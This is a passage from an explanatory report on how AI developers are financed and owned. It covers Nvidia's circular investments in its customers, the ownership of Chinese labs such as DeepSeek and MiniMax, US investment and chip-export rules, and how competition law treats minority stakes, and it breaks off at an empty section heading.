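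Those points are true but, as Stanciuc notes, they do not answer the critics, because Groq can keep its technology and still be unable to compete as it did before. A licence to a chip design is worth much less to another company if the people who understand the design work for Nvidia. Nvidia reportedly paid $20 billion, and what remained of Groq was valued at $3.5 billion, which suggests that most of Groq's value moved with those people.

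Poolside is a better example for the companies' defence, since its founders stayed and investors still value it highly. It also had few good alternatives. According to *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026), its founders told shareholders that in late 2025 they had failed to raise $2 billion within six weeks and had lost a large cluster of chips as a result. A start-up in that position may be unable to wait for a merger review, and blocking the deal might not preserve it as a competitor. This defence is much weaker for Groq, which had raised $750 million only three months before Nvidia hired its founder.

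## Nvidia and other chip makers as investors in their customers

Besides hiring start-ups' engineers, Nvidia has bought shares in nearly every Western AI developer willing to sell them. Most of these developers use Nvidia's chips, usually by renting them from a cloud provider, so some of the money Nvidia invests comes back to it as sales. This is known as circular financing. Microsoft's first deal with OpenAI was another example, but Nvidia does it with dozens of companies at once.

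Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October 2026, almost 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026) reported that about half of Nvidia's portfolio was in private companies. By November the portfolio was worth more than $100 billion, and the Wall Street Journal article *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy* (Uberti, Mollica and Galkina, 2026) counted at least 293 deals since 2023. Much of the money has gone to companies that do not develop frontier models, such as the chip maker Intel and the cloud provider CoreWeave, of which Nvidia owns 10%.

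### What Nvidia has paid and what it has promised

Nvidia publishes totals but not the amount it has paid each private company, so the table relies partly on press reports and the developers' announcements.

| Developer | Paid | Promised or planned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reportedly $100 million in October 2024, and at least part of the later $30 billion | $30 billion in February 2026, replacing a September 2025 plan for up to $100 billion |
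| Anthropic | $10 billion at its listing in November 2026, and at least part of the earlier promise | Up to $10 billion in November 2025 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Undisclosed; Nvidia's SpaceX stake was worth $21 billion in June 2026 | Reportedly up to $2 billion in October 2025 |
| Mistral | Undisclosed sums in June 2024 and September 2025 | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Undisclosed sum in April 2025 | None known |
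| Thinking Machines | Undisclosed sums in July 2025 and March 2026 | None known |
| Reflection | Undisclosed part of a $2 billion round in October 2025 | None known |

Nvidia's $100 billion investment in OpenAI was a non-binding plan to invest in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, though news reports still sometimes say the money was invested. Nvidia replaced the plan with a firm promise of $30 billion, but had probably not paid all of it by the summer. In its quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reported adding a net $31.0 billion to its private holdings between late January and late July, and that total includes investments in Anthropic and many smaller companies as well as OpenAI. Nvidia had promised a further $25 billion of investments, subject to conditions, and expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027.

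Nvidia's xAI stake is larger than early reports suggested. Its SpaceX shares were worth $21 billion at the end of June (Fortune, *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares*, 2026). A $2 billion investment at xAI's January valuation would have been worth only about $3 billion at SpaceX's listing price, so Nvidia must have bought many more shares. SpaceX has since become Nvidia's largest listed holding, after Nvidia sold a quarter of its Intel shares (Beren, *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia’s Largest Holding*, 2026).

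### Who else owns the smaller laboratories

Mistral, based in Paris, is the best-known European developer. ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral in September 2025. Siegler lists Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce and Samsung among the other investors.

Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025, mostly from venture capital firms. Nvidia and Google invested at about the same time, and the laboratory was reportedly doing most of its research on Google's chips. Nvidia may have hoped its investment would help win a customer from Google.

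Mira Murati, a former technology chief of OpenAI, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led its first funding round, which raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Nvidia and its competitor AMD also took part. Murati reportedly has the deciding vote on the board. When Nvidia invested again in March 2026, Thinking Machines agreed to use at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that a gigawatt data centre contains about $35 billion worth of Nvidia's products, which is nearly three times Thinking Machines' 2025 valuation. Thinking Machines will therefore need much more money from investors, or a cloud provider willing to buy the chips and rent them out.

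Two former DeepMind researchers started Reflection in 2024. Its owners include the venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed, and Eric Schmidt, who also invested early in Anthropic. Reflection now pays SpaceX $1.8 billion a year for Nvidia chips in Colossus II, almost as much as it raised in its 2025 round. Nvidia owns part of both Reflection and SpaceX. It also owns part of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, as do AMD, Cisco, Oracle and Salesforce.

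### The Anthropic deal step by step

On 18 November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which would run Claude on Nvidia's systems. Until then, Anthropic had relied mainly on Amazon and Google, which both design chips that compete with Nvidia's.

Nvidia and Microsoft buy new shares from Anthropic. Anthropic pays Microsoft over several years as it uses Azure, and Microsoft spends part of that money on Nvidia's hardware. If Nvidia and Microsoft invested the full $15 billion, they would supply half of the $30 billion Anthropic is to spend on Azure, and Anthropic would have to get the rest from its customers or other investors. Microsoft would get $6 of sales for every dollar it invested.

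Nvidia's return is harder to work out because the companies have not published how much of the Azure bill pays for chips. If half of it does, Nvidia gets $15 billion of sales from its $10 billion investment. At its gross margin of about 75%, that would produce about $11.3 billion in gross profit, slightly more than it invested. Its gross profit would equal its investment if about 44% of the bill went on its products.

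Nvidia would also still own the shares. Anthropic was worth about $350 billion when the deal was announced and about $1.1 trillion when it listed a year later, so shares bought on the original terms had more than doubled in value even after dilution. Nvidia has probably made more from the shares than it will from the chips, whereas the usual worry about this kind of deal is that the supplier trades its products for worthless shares.

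Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had grown to $47 billion by the time Anthropic listed, when Nvidia and Microsoft bought another $11 billion of its shares. Their investments, at most $26 billion in total, would cover about 55% of that commitment, but Anthropic no longer needed their money to meet it.

### AMD pays in shares and Broadcom lends

In October 2025, AMD, the second-largest maker of AI graphics chips, gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips over several years. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, as it installs the chips and as AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, the highest of which is $600.

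AMD's warrant to OpenAI works like a discount on the chips, but the size of the discount depends on AMD's share price. All 160 million shares would have been worth about $26 billion at the price just before the announcement, and would be worth $96 billion at $600 a share. The warrant dilutes AMD's other shareholders, but they give up the full 10% only if their own shares have become much more valuable and OpenAI has bought all the chips. If OpenAI runs out of money, AMD loses future sales but keeps most of the shares, whereas Nvidia would also lose its investment. Meta received a similar warrant from AMD in February 2026.

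Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce its TPU chips, instead lends to a customer, Anthropic. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom, which agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes as payment for the quarterly fees. Rijo explains that Anthropic cannot draw the money in cash. Interest is normally 9% a year, or 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, and is added to the debt each quarter.

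If Anthropic used notes to pay $1 billion of fees and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Both rates are well above the roughly 5% at which Nvidia borrowed for ten years in June. Anthropic has enough cash to pay the fees directly, so the notes may matter more as insurance against a bad year than as a source of money. If it does use them, Broadcom will have supplied chips without yet receiving any cash for them.

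### The case against circular financing

Critics mainly argue that suppliers' money makes demand for chips look stronger than it is, and that it ties the companies' fortunes so closely together that one failure could spread. Dayen (2026) makes both arguments in *The Bank of Nvidia*. He compares chip purchases to bank deposits that Nvidia lends out again, and argues that the company is using its wealth to control the AI industry in ways that threaten the wider economy.

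James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed". If spending on AI fell, Nvidia would lose sales and its investments would lose value at the same time.

Central banks have similar concerns. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes underlying demand hard to judge. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the US Federal Reserve found that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that borrowers pledge as security, while also holding shares in the borrowers. The chip makers could therefore lose much more in a downturn than their reported debts suggest. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that seven large companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, had more than $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and purchase commitments that did not count as debt. That total is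 the most they could have to pay, over many years.

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for OpenAI. In August 2026 it promised to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's rent and power payments for a planned data-centre campus in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is developing the site, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. In exchange, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, starting in about 2028, and ends if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. It is more than three times the size of Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, but lists of shareholders don't show it.

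### The reply, tested against the figures for 2026

Nvidia's defenders answer that people and businesses want AI, and that their spending ultimately pays for the chips. *Jensen Huang is back, but his departure exposed something* (Jacobides, 2026) gives a good economic reason for a supplier to invest. A cloud provider, a developer and a power company may all do well if they expand together, but each has reason to wait for the others. Nvidia's money can get them all to start. But the next data centre will be worth building only if customers keep paying enough to cover the cost.

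Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper limit on how much of its revenue could be circular. Its sales in the nine months to October were $293.6 billion, so even if all the money it spent on shares had come back as chip orders, those orders would have been about 20% of sales. The figure must be lower, because Intel and some of the other companies it invested in are not major buyers of its chips. Nvidia's sales were also $146 billion higher than in the same months of 2025, while its spending on shares was $53 billion higher, so the extra investment could explain at most a little over a third of the growth. The Ohio guarantee does not change this estimate, because it will not support any sales for at least another year.

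The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). They can pay for chips out of profits from advertising, software and other businesses. But they buy some of those chips to rent to OpenAI and Anthropic, so their orders depend partly on whether those two developers can pay.

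Anthropic can clearly pay for its compute with money from customers. Mowshowitz noted before the listing that it had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, so investors had paid for only about $10 billion of its spending since it was founded, and customers for nearly all the rest. The critics' argument fits OpenAI much better, because it had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still needs new investment to pay for much of its compute.

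CoreWeave looks weaker still. Jacobides found that it made an operating profit of $207 million in the September quarter but owed $846 million in net interest. Nvidia has agreed to rent capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, and has made up to $32 billion of such commitments to specialist cloud providers. These providers can borrow partly because lenders know that Nvidia will rent the capacity if nobody else does.

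Nvidia's customers have been taking longer to pay. In late January they owed it $38.5 billion, equal to about 51 days of sales at that quarter's rate. By late July they owed $63.1 billion, or about 60 days of sales. Nvidia sometimes gives financially strong customers up to a year to pay for large data centres. The increase in payment time is modest, but letting customers pay later is a form of supplier credit that a count of Nvidia's shareholdings leaves out.

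The long-term figures are more worrying. Jacobides cites an estimate from the consulting firm BCG that customers outside China would need to spend $2.6 trillion a year on AI by 2030 to pay for the planned data centres. Businesses would supply $1.8 trillion of that, including about $940 billion on top of their existing technology budgets. BCG's researchers think people will find enough new uses for AI as it gets cheaper. But in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised sales of only about $100 billion, less than a quarter of Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales by October. The current figures support Nvidia's defence, but they cannot show that customers will pay for the planned data centres.

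### What happened when AI shares fell

The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St. Nvidia's market value, which had passed $5 trillion in 2025, was about $3.7 trillion on 18 November. Nvidia reported record revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October and expected about $130 billion in the next quarter, which is a week longer. These figures suggest that the fall in share prices has not yet reduced demand for its chips, but the evidence is weak because customers order chips months in advance.

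There is better evidence that the companies' fortunes are connected. Huang resigned on 12 November in a scandal over his relationship with an executive at a cloud company in Singapore. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* attributed Nvidia's investing largely to his determination to keep demand for its chips strong, and his departure raised doubts about whether the investing would continue. On 23 November Nvidia announced his return, and the share prices of two cloud providers it partly owns, CoreWeave and Nebius, jumped by over 20%. Some of that rise may have reflected relief about Nvidia's management in general, but investors clearly thought these companies depended on Nvidia.

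The danger to Nvidia is smaller than the phrase "double exposed" suggests. Its shareholdings produced gains of $23.7 billion in the first half of its fiscal year, about 17% of its pre-tax profit, but only $1.8 billion in the third quarter. If its $100 billion portfolio lost half its value, the loss would be less than one quarter's operating income, which was $77.5 billion. Nvidia has much more at stake in its commitments to suppliers, which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months. It can cancel or change some of them, but a sudden fall in orders could leave it paying for chips it can't sell.

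### Who gets the chips when they are scarce

When Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, it decides whose orders to fill first. It could use that power to help a developer it partly owns, most easily by supplying the cloud provider that the developer rents from. After announcing in 2025 that it planned to invest in OpenAI, Nvidia promised to treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it owns a stake in them.

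There is some evidence that Nvidia has favoured certain cloud providers. In 2023, when its H100 chips were scarce, CoreWeave received large early supplies soon after Nvidia had invested in it. Press reports said this was partly because Nvidia wanted to strengthen cloud providers that were not designing their own chips. CoreWeave and Nebius were also among the first five cloud providers to receive Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, in autumn 2026. The other three were Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so Nvidia did not limit early access to companies it partly owns, and it included a company whose chips compete with its own.

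Nobody has published evidence that Nvidia withheld chips from one developer to help another in which it had a stake. But Nvidia does not publish its allocations, so outsiders would struggle to detect a modest preference. Delivering one developer's chips three months early would matter, since Anthropic's lead in November was only about four months of progress.

Nvidia also has less reason to choose among developers than an investor with a single large stake would. It owns part of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so helping one in ways that hurt the others would damage its own investments. It has a much stronger reason to favour customers who might otherwise buy chips from Google, Amazon or AMD. The Information described its investments as a way to fend off competition, and the Ohio guarantee does this directly by keeping other companies' chips off most of the site. Jacobides points out that a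 cloud provider that depends on Nvidia's support would also have to find someone else to finance a change of supplier. Nvidia's investments are therefore probably a greater threat to rival chip makers than to rival developers.

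## China's developers and their owners

China's developers now raise most of their money from Chinese companies and funds, unlike the Western developers in which Nvidia has invested. Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune with a hedge fund, controls DeepSeek. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each run a laboratory inside a much larger internet business. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu are independent companies, though Alibaba and Tencent have invested in all three. Zhipu makes the Z.ai models and renamed its listed company Z.AI in July 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026).

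### DeepSeek's founder and his new investors

Liang co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models, and used its money to start DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, and these gave DeepSeek an early supply of compute. DeepSeek took no outside investment for its first three years. High-Flyer is not among the reported investors in either of DeepSeek's 2026 funding rounds, so Liang now seems to be the main link between the two companies.

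DeepSeek's first funding round, in June 2026, raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion). Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, making him the largest investor in his own company's round. Tencent put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Jiang's source valued DeepSeek at 400 billion yuan after the round, while 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地*, gives about 330 billion. DeepSeek has not published the terms.

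DeepSeek's second round raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) calls it the largest venture financing a Chinese AI company has ever secured. According to the technology site 智东西's summary of reporting by The Information, DeepSeek doubled its target partway through because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and it wanted protection against an AI bubble.

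Company records from November show how Liang kept control. The 31 new investors bought shares in a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. In a limited partnership, the general partner makes the decisions, and the other partners mainly have a claim on the profits. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengyan's general partner, a company that supplied only 0.0001% of the partnership's capital. Liang therefore controls how the partnership votes its DeepSeek shares.

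IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang Wenfeng still owns 67.42% of DeepSeek, counting indirect holdings. He had 84.29% after the first funding round, and dilution alone would have reduced that to about 69.6%. Either he has given up a few more shares or the two estimates use different methods.

Investors accepted other unusual terms. First-round investors reportedly cannot sell for five years. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, cites people close to the second round who said DeepSeek vetted investors, gave them little information and left almost no room to negotiate. Demand was so strong that some companies invested through other investors' funds. One such fund, run by the investment firm Monolith, put in 7.5 billion yuan and is backed by 13 listed companies, including the bubble-tea chain Mixue and the chip maker MetaX.

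DeepSeek has reportedly hired CITIC Securities, which also invested in the second round, to prepare a listing in Shanghai in 2027. The prospectus would have to disclose much more about DeepSeek's ownership.

### State money and what a small stake can confer

State-backed investors supplied 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first. They invested about 28.5 billion yuan for a little under 5% of the company. The largest were China Mobile and CITIC Securities, with about 8 billion yuan each. Both invested through Liang's partnership, so they have no votes.

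The national AI fund, which the central government set up in 2025 with about 60 billion yuan, invested about 1 billion yuan in the first round and was the only outside investor that did not have to go through a vehicle managed by Liang. It reportedly invested another billion yuan in the second round, but none of the 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan matches the fund.

Company records suggest that the fund bought shares directly again. DeepSeek issued slightly more new capital than the partnership received. The difference is 0.16% of the company, exactly what 1 billion yuan would buy at the round's valuation. If so, the fund owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek in total.

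A stake of 0.4% carries little voting power, but a state investor can negotiate rights out of proportion to its shares. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of one of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiaries and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Such holdings are often called golden shares. A director can see the company's plans and object to them early, even without the votes to block them.

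The agreement that would show whether the national AI fund has a similar right at DeepSeek is not public. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) reports that Liang has 100% of the votes, but also that the fund is exempt from the ban on votes for outside investors. These cannot both be literally true. The fund may have too few ordinary votes to matter, or it may have a special right over certain decisions.

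The state's investors don't all seem to follow one plan. According to 杨, one state-backed investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not let it invest through a vehicle like Liang's. The government also has strong powers that don't depend on owning shares. For example, a developer must register a chatbot with China's internet regulator before offering it to the public. The state's stakes in DeepSeek probably matter more for the information and access they bring than for any power they add over the company.

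### The laboratories inside Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent

Alibaba develops the Qwen models, many of which anyone can download. In February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than twice what DeepSeek raised across its two funding rounds. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong.

ByteDance, the private company that owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot. The company has said that international investors own about 60% of it, its founder Zhang Yiming about 20% and its staff about 20%. Zhang reportedly has more than half of the votes.

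Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and develops the Hunyuan models. Its largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch investment company controlled by the South African group Naspers. Prosus owns a little under a quarter of Tencent's shares. Like Google, Tencent can pay for AI research with profits from its other businesses.

### The independent companies

Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded in 2023, grew much more valuable after it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported that the company had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars). Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, put the valuation at $30 billion. By August, Moonshot was seeking more money at a $50 billion valuation before a planned listing in Hong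 Kong, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). The current ownership stakes and voting rights in Moonshot are not public.

MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and, as a result, much more is known about their owners. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had 22.65% of its shares in August, according to the company's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). Most of his shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 69% of the votes. On a few matters, such as changes to the company's constitution, Hong Kong's rules give every share one vote. Alibaba is the largest outside shareholder, with 11.36% of the shares but only 3.7% of the votes on ordinary matters. The owner of the video-game company miHoYo has 4.6% of the shares.

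Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its chairman, Liu Debing, had an interest in 20.82% of the shares at the listing, according to etnet's *Company Information*. His percentage has since fallen slightly because the company sold new shares in July (Knowledge Atlas Technology, *Completion of Placing of New H Shares under General Mandate*, 2026). Investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities, including Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu, bought stakes before the listing. In June, Zhipu was worth about $95 billion, more than DeepSeek and more than five times as much as MiniMax.

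### Alibaba as rival, shareholder and supplier

Alibaba owns part of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, and competes with all three through its Qwen models. It also runs China's largest cloud business, which sells compute to AI developers. Its position resembles Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, but extends to more companies.

Alibaba's largest known investment in another AI developer was in Moonshot. Alibaba reported paying about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company in the year to March 2024. Nearly half of this was reportedly credit for Alibaba's cloud services instead of cash. Moonshot needed compute anyway, but it could spend the credit only with Alibaba.

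Paying in credit also made the stake cost Alibaba less than its stated price. If $400 million of the price was credit, and each dollar's worth of cloud services cost Alibaba 70 cents to provide, the credit would have cost it $280 million and the whole stake $680 million. The credit would have cost even less if Alibaba had spare chips, but close to its full value if Alibaba had to turn away paying customers to serve Moonshot.

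Moonshot has issued many new shares since Alibaba held 36% of the company, a figure news reports still sometimes give. Moonshot raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.3 billion in 2024, $500 million at $4.3 billion around the end of 2025, and $3.5 billion at $35 billion in July 2026. If Alibaba had bought nothing more, those three rounds alone would have reduced its stake to about 26%. Moonshot also raised money at other times, and Alibaba took part in some rounds, so its actual stake could be higher or lower. Even a 20% stake would be worth $7 billion at the July valuation, almost nine times what Alibaba paid in 2024.

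Alibaba led a $600 million funding round for MiniMax in March 2024, according to Wikiwand's *MiniMax Group*, and also sells it cloud services. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026) records that the company spent $10.0 million on Alibaba's cloud in 2024 and $75.9 million in 2025. The 2025 figure was 30% of MiniMax's research and development spending and almost as much as its revenue of $79.0 million. MiniMax spent another $75.6 million on Alibaba's cloud in the first half of 2026.

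Hong Kong's rules require a listed company to set yearly limits on its business with a large shareholder. In August 2026 MiniMax proposed raising its limits on buying cloud services from Alibaba.

| Year | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $115 million | $300 million |
| 2027 | $125 million | $400 million |
| 2028 | $135 million | $500 million |

These are caps, and MiniMax has not committed to spending that much. If it reached all three, it would pay Alibaba a total of $1.2 billion. Alibaba's stake in MiniMax was worth about $1.4 billion at the price of the new shares MiniMax sold in July, so MiniMax's value to Alibaba as a customer may become comparable to the value of the stake.

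Alibaba also pays to use MiniMax's models in some of its own products. These payments are small by comparison, at about $0.5 million in the first half of 2026, though the limit for 2028 is $33 million.

Alibaba has one of the nine seats on MiniMax's board, held by Chen Yingjie, a managing director in Alibaba's investment department. Neither Amazon nor Google has a seat on Anthropic's board. Chen abstained when MiniMax's board approved the new cloud limits, and Alibaba could not vote its shares on them. MiniMax also promises to compare Alibaba's prices with those of at least two independent suppliers. These rules should help stop Alibaba from overcharging MiniMax, but they don't prevent Chen from learning about MiniMax's other plans, including how it intends to compete with Qwen.

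### Tencent's stakes in the same companies

Tencent has invested in the same three independent companies and in DeepSeek, where Alibaba is not among the reported investors.

| Developer | Alibaba's stake | Tencent's stake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None known | About 4%, without votes |
| Moonshot | About 36% in early 2024; current figure not public | Investor since 2024; size not public |
| MiniMax | 11.36% in August 2026 | About 2%, if it has neither bought nor sold since the listing |
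| Zhipu | Investor since 2023 | Investor since 2023 |

The DeepSeek figure combines Tencent's stakes from both rounds. Tencent supplied 9.6% of the money in Hangzhou Chengyan, which gives it an indirect 1.65% of DeepSeek. It also invested 10 billion yuan in the first round for another 2.5% to 3%, depending on the valuation, before the second round diluted that stake. According to saranormous, Image Frame Investment, a Tencent company, held 2.8% of MiniMax before the listing. The MiniMax figure adjusts that stake for the shares MiniMax has issued since.

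Tencent's stakes are smaller than Alibaba's, but they give it a claim on the profits of most of its main independent competitors. Some investment firms that don't develop models also hold stakes in competing developers, which is known as common ownership. IDG Capital has invested in MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Legend Capital has invested in Zhipu and DeepSeek.

Chip makers have also begun to invest in their customers. The memory maker CXMT and the chip manufacturer SMIC joined DeepSeek's second funding round, according to 智东西's summary. DeepSeek may need their products if it cannot get enough of Nvidia's.

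### American limits on investment

Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has barred Americans from making many new investments in advanced Chinese AI companies. The rule bans investment in companies that train a model using more than 10²⁵ computational operations, and requires investors to notify the Treasury if training uses more than 10²³. The limit for a ban is lower for models trained mainly on biological data. The rule also bans investment in AI for military or mass-surveillance use, regardless of how much computation is used to train it.

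A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters a model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. DeepSeek's V3 model from December 2024 used 37 billion parameters for each fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Under this test alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek by giving notice. A model that took just over three times as much computation would have exceeded the threshold for a ban. The leading Chinese models of 2026 have probably exceeded it.

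The rule has large exceptions. Americans can generally buy shares that already trade on a stock exchange, and they do not have to sell stakes they bought before the rule took effect. An American fund that could not join Moonshot's private funding rounds could still buy shares in MiniMax or Alibaba. Congress wrote a broader version of the restrictions into law in December 2025 and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations, so the details may change in 2027.

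### Chips and the rule on remote access

Washington restricts chip sales separately, through export licences. Since October 2023, it has required licences for advanced chips sold to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department added Zhipu to its list of restricted companies in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Being on that list does not by itself stop Americans from buying Zhipu's shares.

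Chinese developers could still rent chips without importing them. For example, a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia's chips, keep them in Malaysia and let Moonshot train a model on them over the internet.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this practice. It requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported the same month that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. A White House official had already accused Moonshot in July of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

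The rule may also affect the balance of power between Chinese companies. A developer that can't rent chips abroad has to buy its own or rent them in China, where Alibaba is the largest cloud provider and Tencent is also a large one. Moonshot could therefore become more dependent on Alibaba and Tencent, which are both shareholders in Moonshot and need chips for their own models. DeepSeek has more money to build its own data centres, but it will compete for the same limited supply of chips.

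### The links that remain

Because of the rules, Chinese and American developers now raise new private investment from largely separate groups of investors. All the named investors in DeepSeek's second round are Chinese companies or funds, and no Chinese company is known to own a significant stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

American investors still own stakes in some Chinese developers from older investments, but the rules make it hard for them to invest more. Susquehanna, General Atlantic and Carlyle own part of ByteDance, with Susquehanna reportedly holding about 15%. MiniMax's filing also lists a fund that IDG set up with the American investor Jim Breyer.

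Listed shares are a larger and more permanent link. American pension and index funds own shares in Alibaba and Tencent, and through them small parts of Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. They usually own a claim on a company registered in the Cayman Islands. Because Chinese law limits foreign ownership of internet businesses, such companies often control the licensed Chinese operations through contracts instead of shares. Foreign shareholders would have little protection if Beijing decided not to recognise those contracts.

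ByteDance has a more direct connection to OpenAI's partners through TikTok. In January 2026 it transferred much of TikTok's American business to a joint venture and kept 19.9%. Oracle and MGX, both partners in OpenAI's Stargate programme, took 15% each. The venture runs a video app and does not develop frontier models, so Oracle and MGX gain no stake through it in Doubao, ByteDance's AI model.

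## What competition authorities have decided about these ties

Between 2023 and 2025, competition authorities in Britain, Germany, the European Union and the United States examined the largest Western ties. None ordered a company to give up a stake. In most cases they decided they had no power to review the deal, so they never ruled on whether it harmed competition.

### When a minority stake counts as a merger

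Legislators wrote merger law mainly for full takeovers, and countries differ on which deals short of a takeover their authorities can review. The European Commission has the narrowest powers. It can review a deal only if the buyer gains lasting control, meaning decisive influence over the other company's strategy. German law also covers purchases that bring a buyer to 25% of a company's capital or votes, and smaller stakes that give the buyer "competitively significant influence".

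The British test is broader and vaguer. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), sets out three levels of control. A company with a controlling interest in another normally holds a majority of its votes. A company with de facto control has no majority but can in practice determine the other's commercial policy. A company with material influence can affect that policy but not decide it.

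The law firm Macfarlanes describes material influence as the lowest level of control that can count as a merger. It can come from board seats, loans or supply contracts instead of shares. For AI developers, the CMA also looks at compute commitments and distribution agreements that leave the developer dependent on the other company. It can act when a buyer first gains material influence and again if the buyer moves to a higher level of control, but generally only within four months of the deal closing or becoming public. The deal must also meet a size test based on the target's British sales or the companies' combined share of supply.

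Harbour, a cloud provider, owns 30% of Larch, the invented developer, in non-voting shares. The European Commission could not review that stake because Harbour does not control Larch. In Germany the stake would count as a merger if Larch did enough business there. Whether it counted as one in Britain would depend on whether Harbour could affect Larch's plans in some other way, for example through a cloud contract.

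American law sets no minimum stake. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids a company from buying any part of another's stock if the purchase may substantially lessen competition, though it exempts shares bought solely as an investment. In the leading precedent, which closely resembles the AI deals, the chemical company DuPont owned 23% of General Motors and also sold it paint and fabrics. The Supreme Court held in 1957 that the stake broke the law because it was likely to give DuPont an unfair advantage over other suppliers. DuPont had bought the shares about 40 years earlier, so American authorities have far longer to act than the CMA does.

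US competition authorities may not hear about a deal in advance, because companies generally don't have to report purchases of non-voting shares, such as Amazon's and Google's in Anthropic. Section 7 of the Clayton Act still applies to those purchases.

Section 8 of the same act bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, unless the companies are small or compete very little. The authorities do not have to prove harm. They also apply the ban to a company that has different people representing it on the boards of two competitors.

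### Nine decisions in Europe

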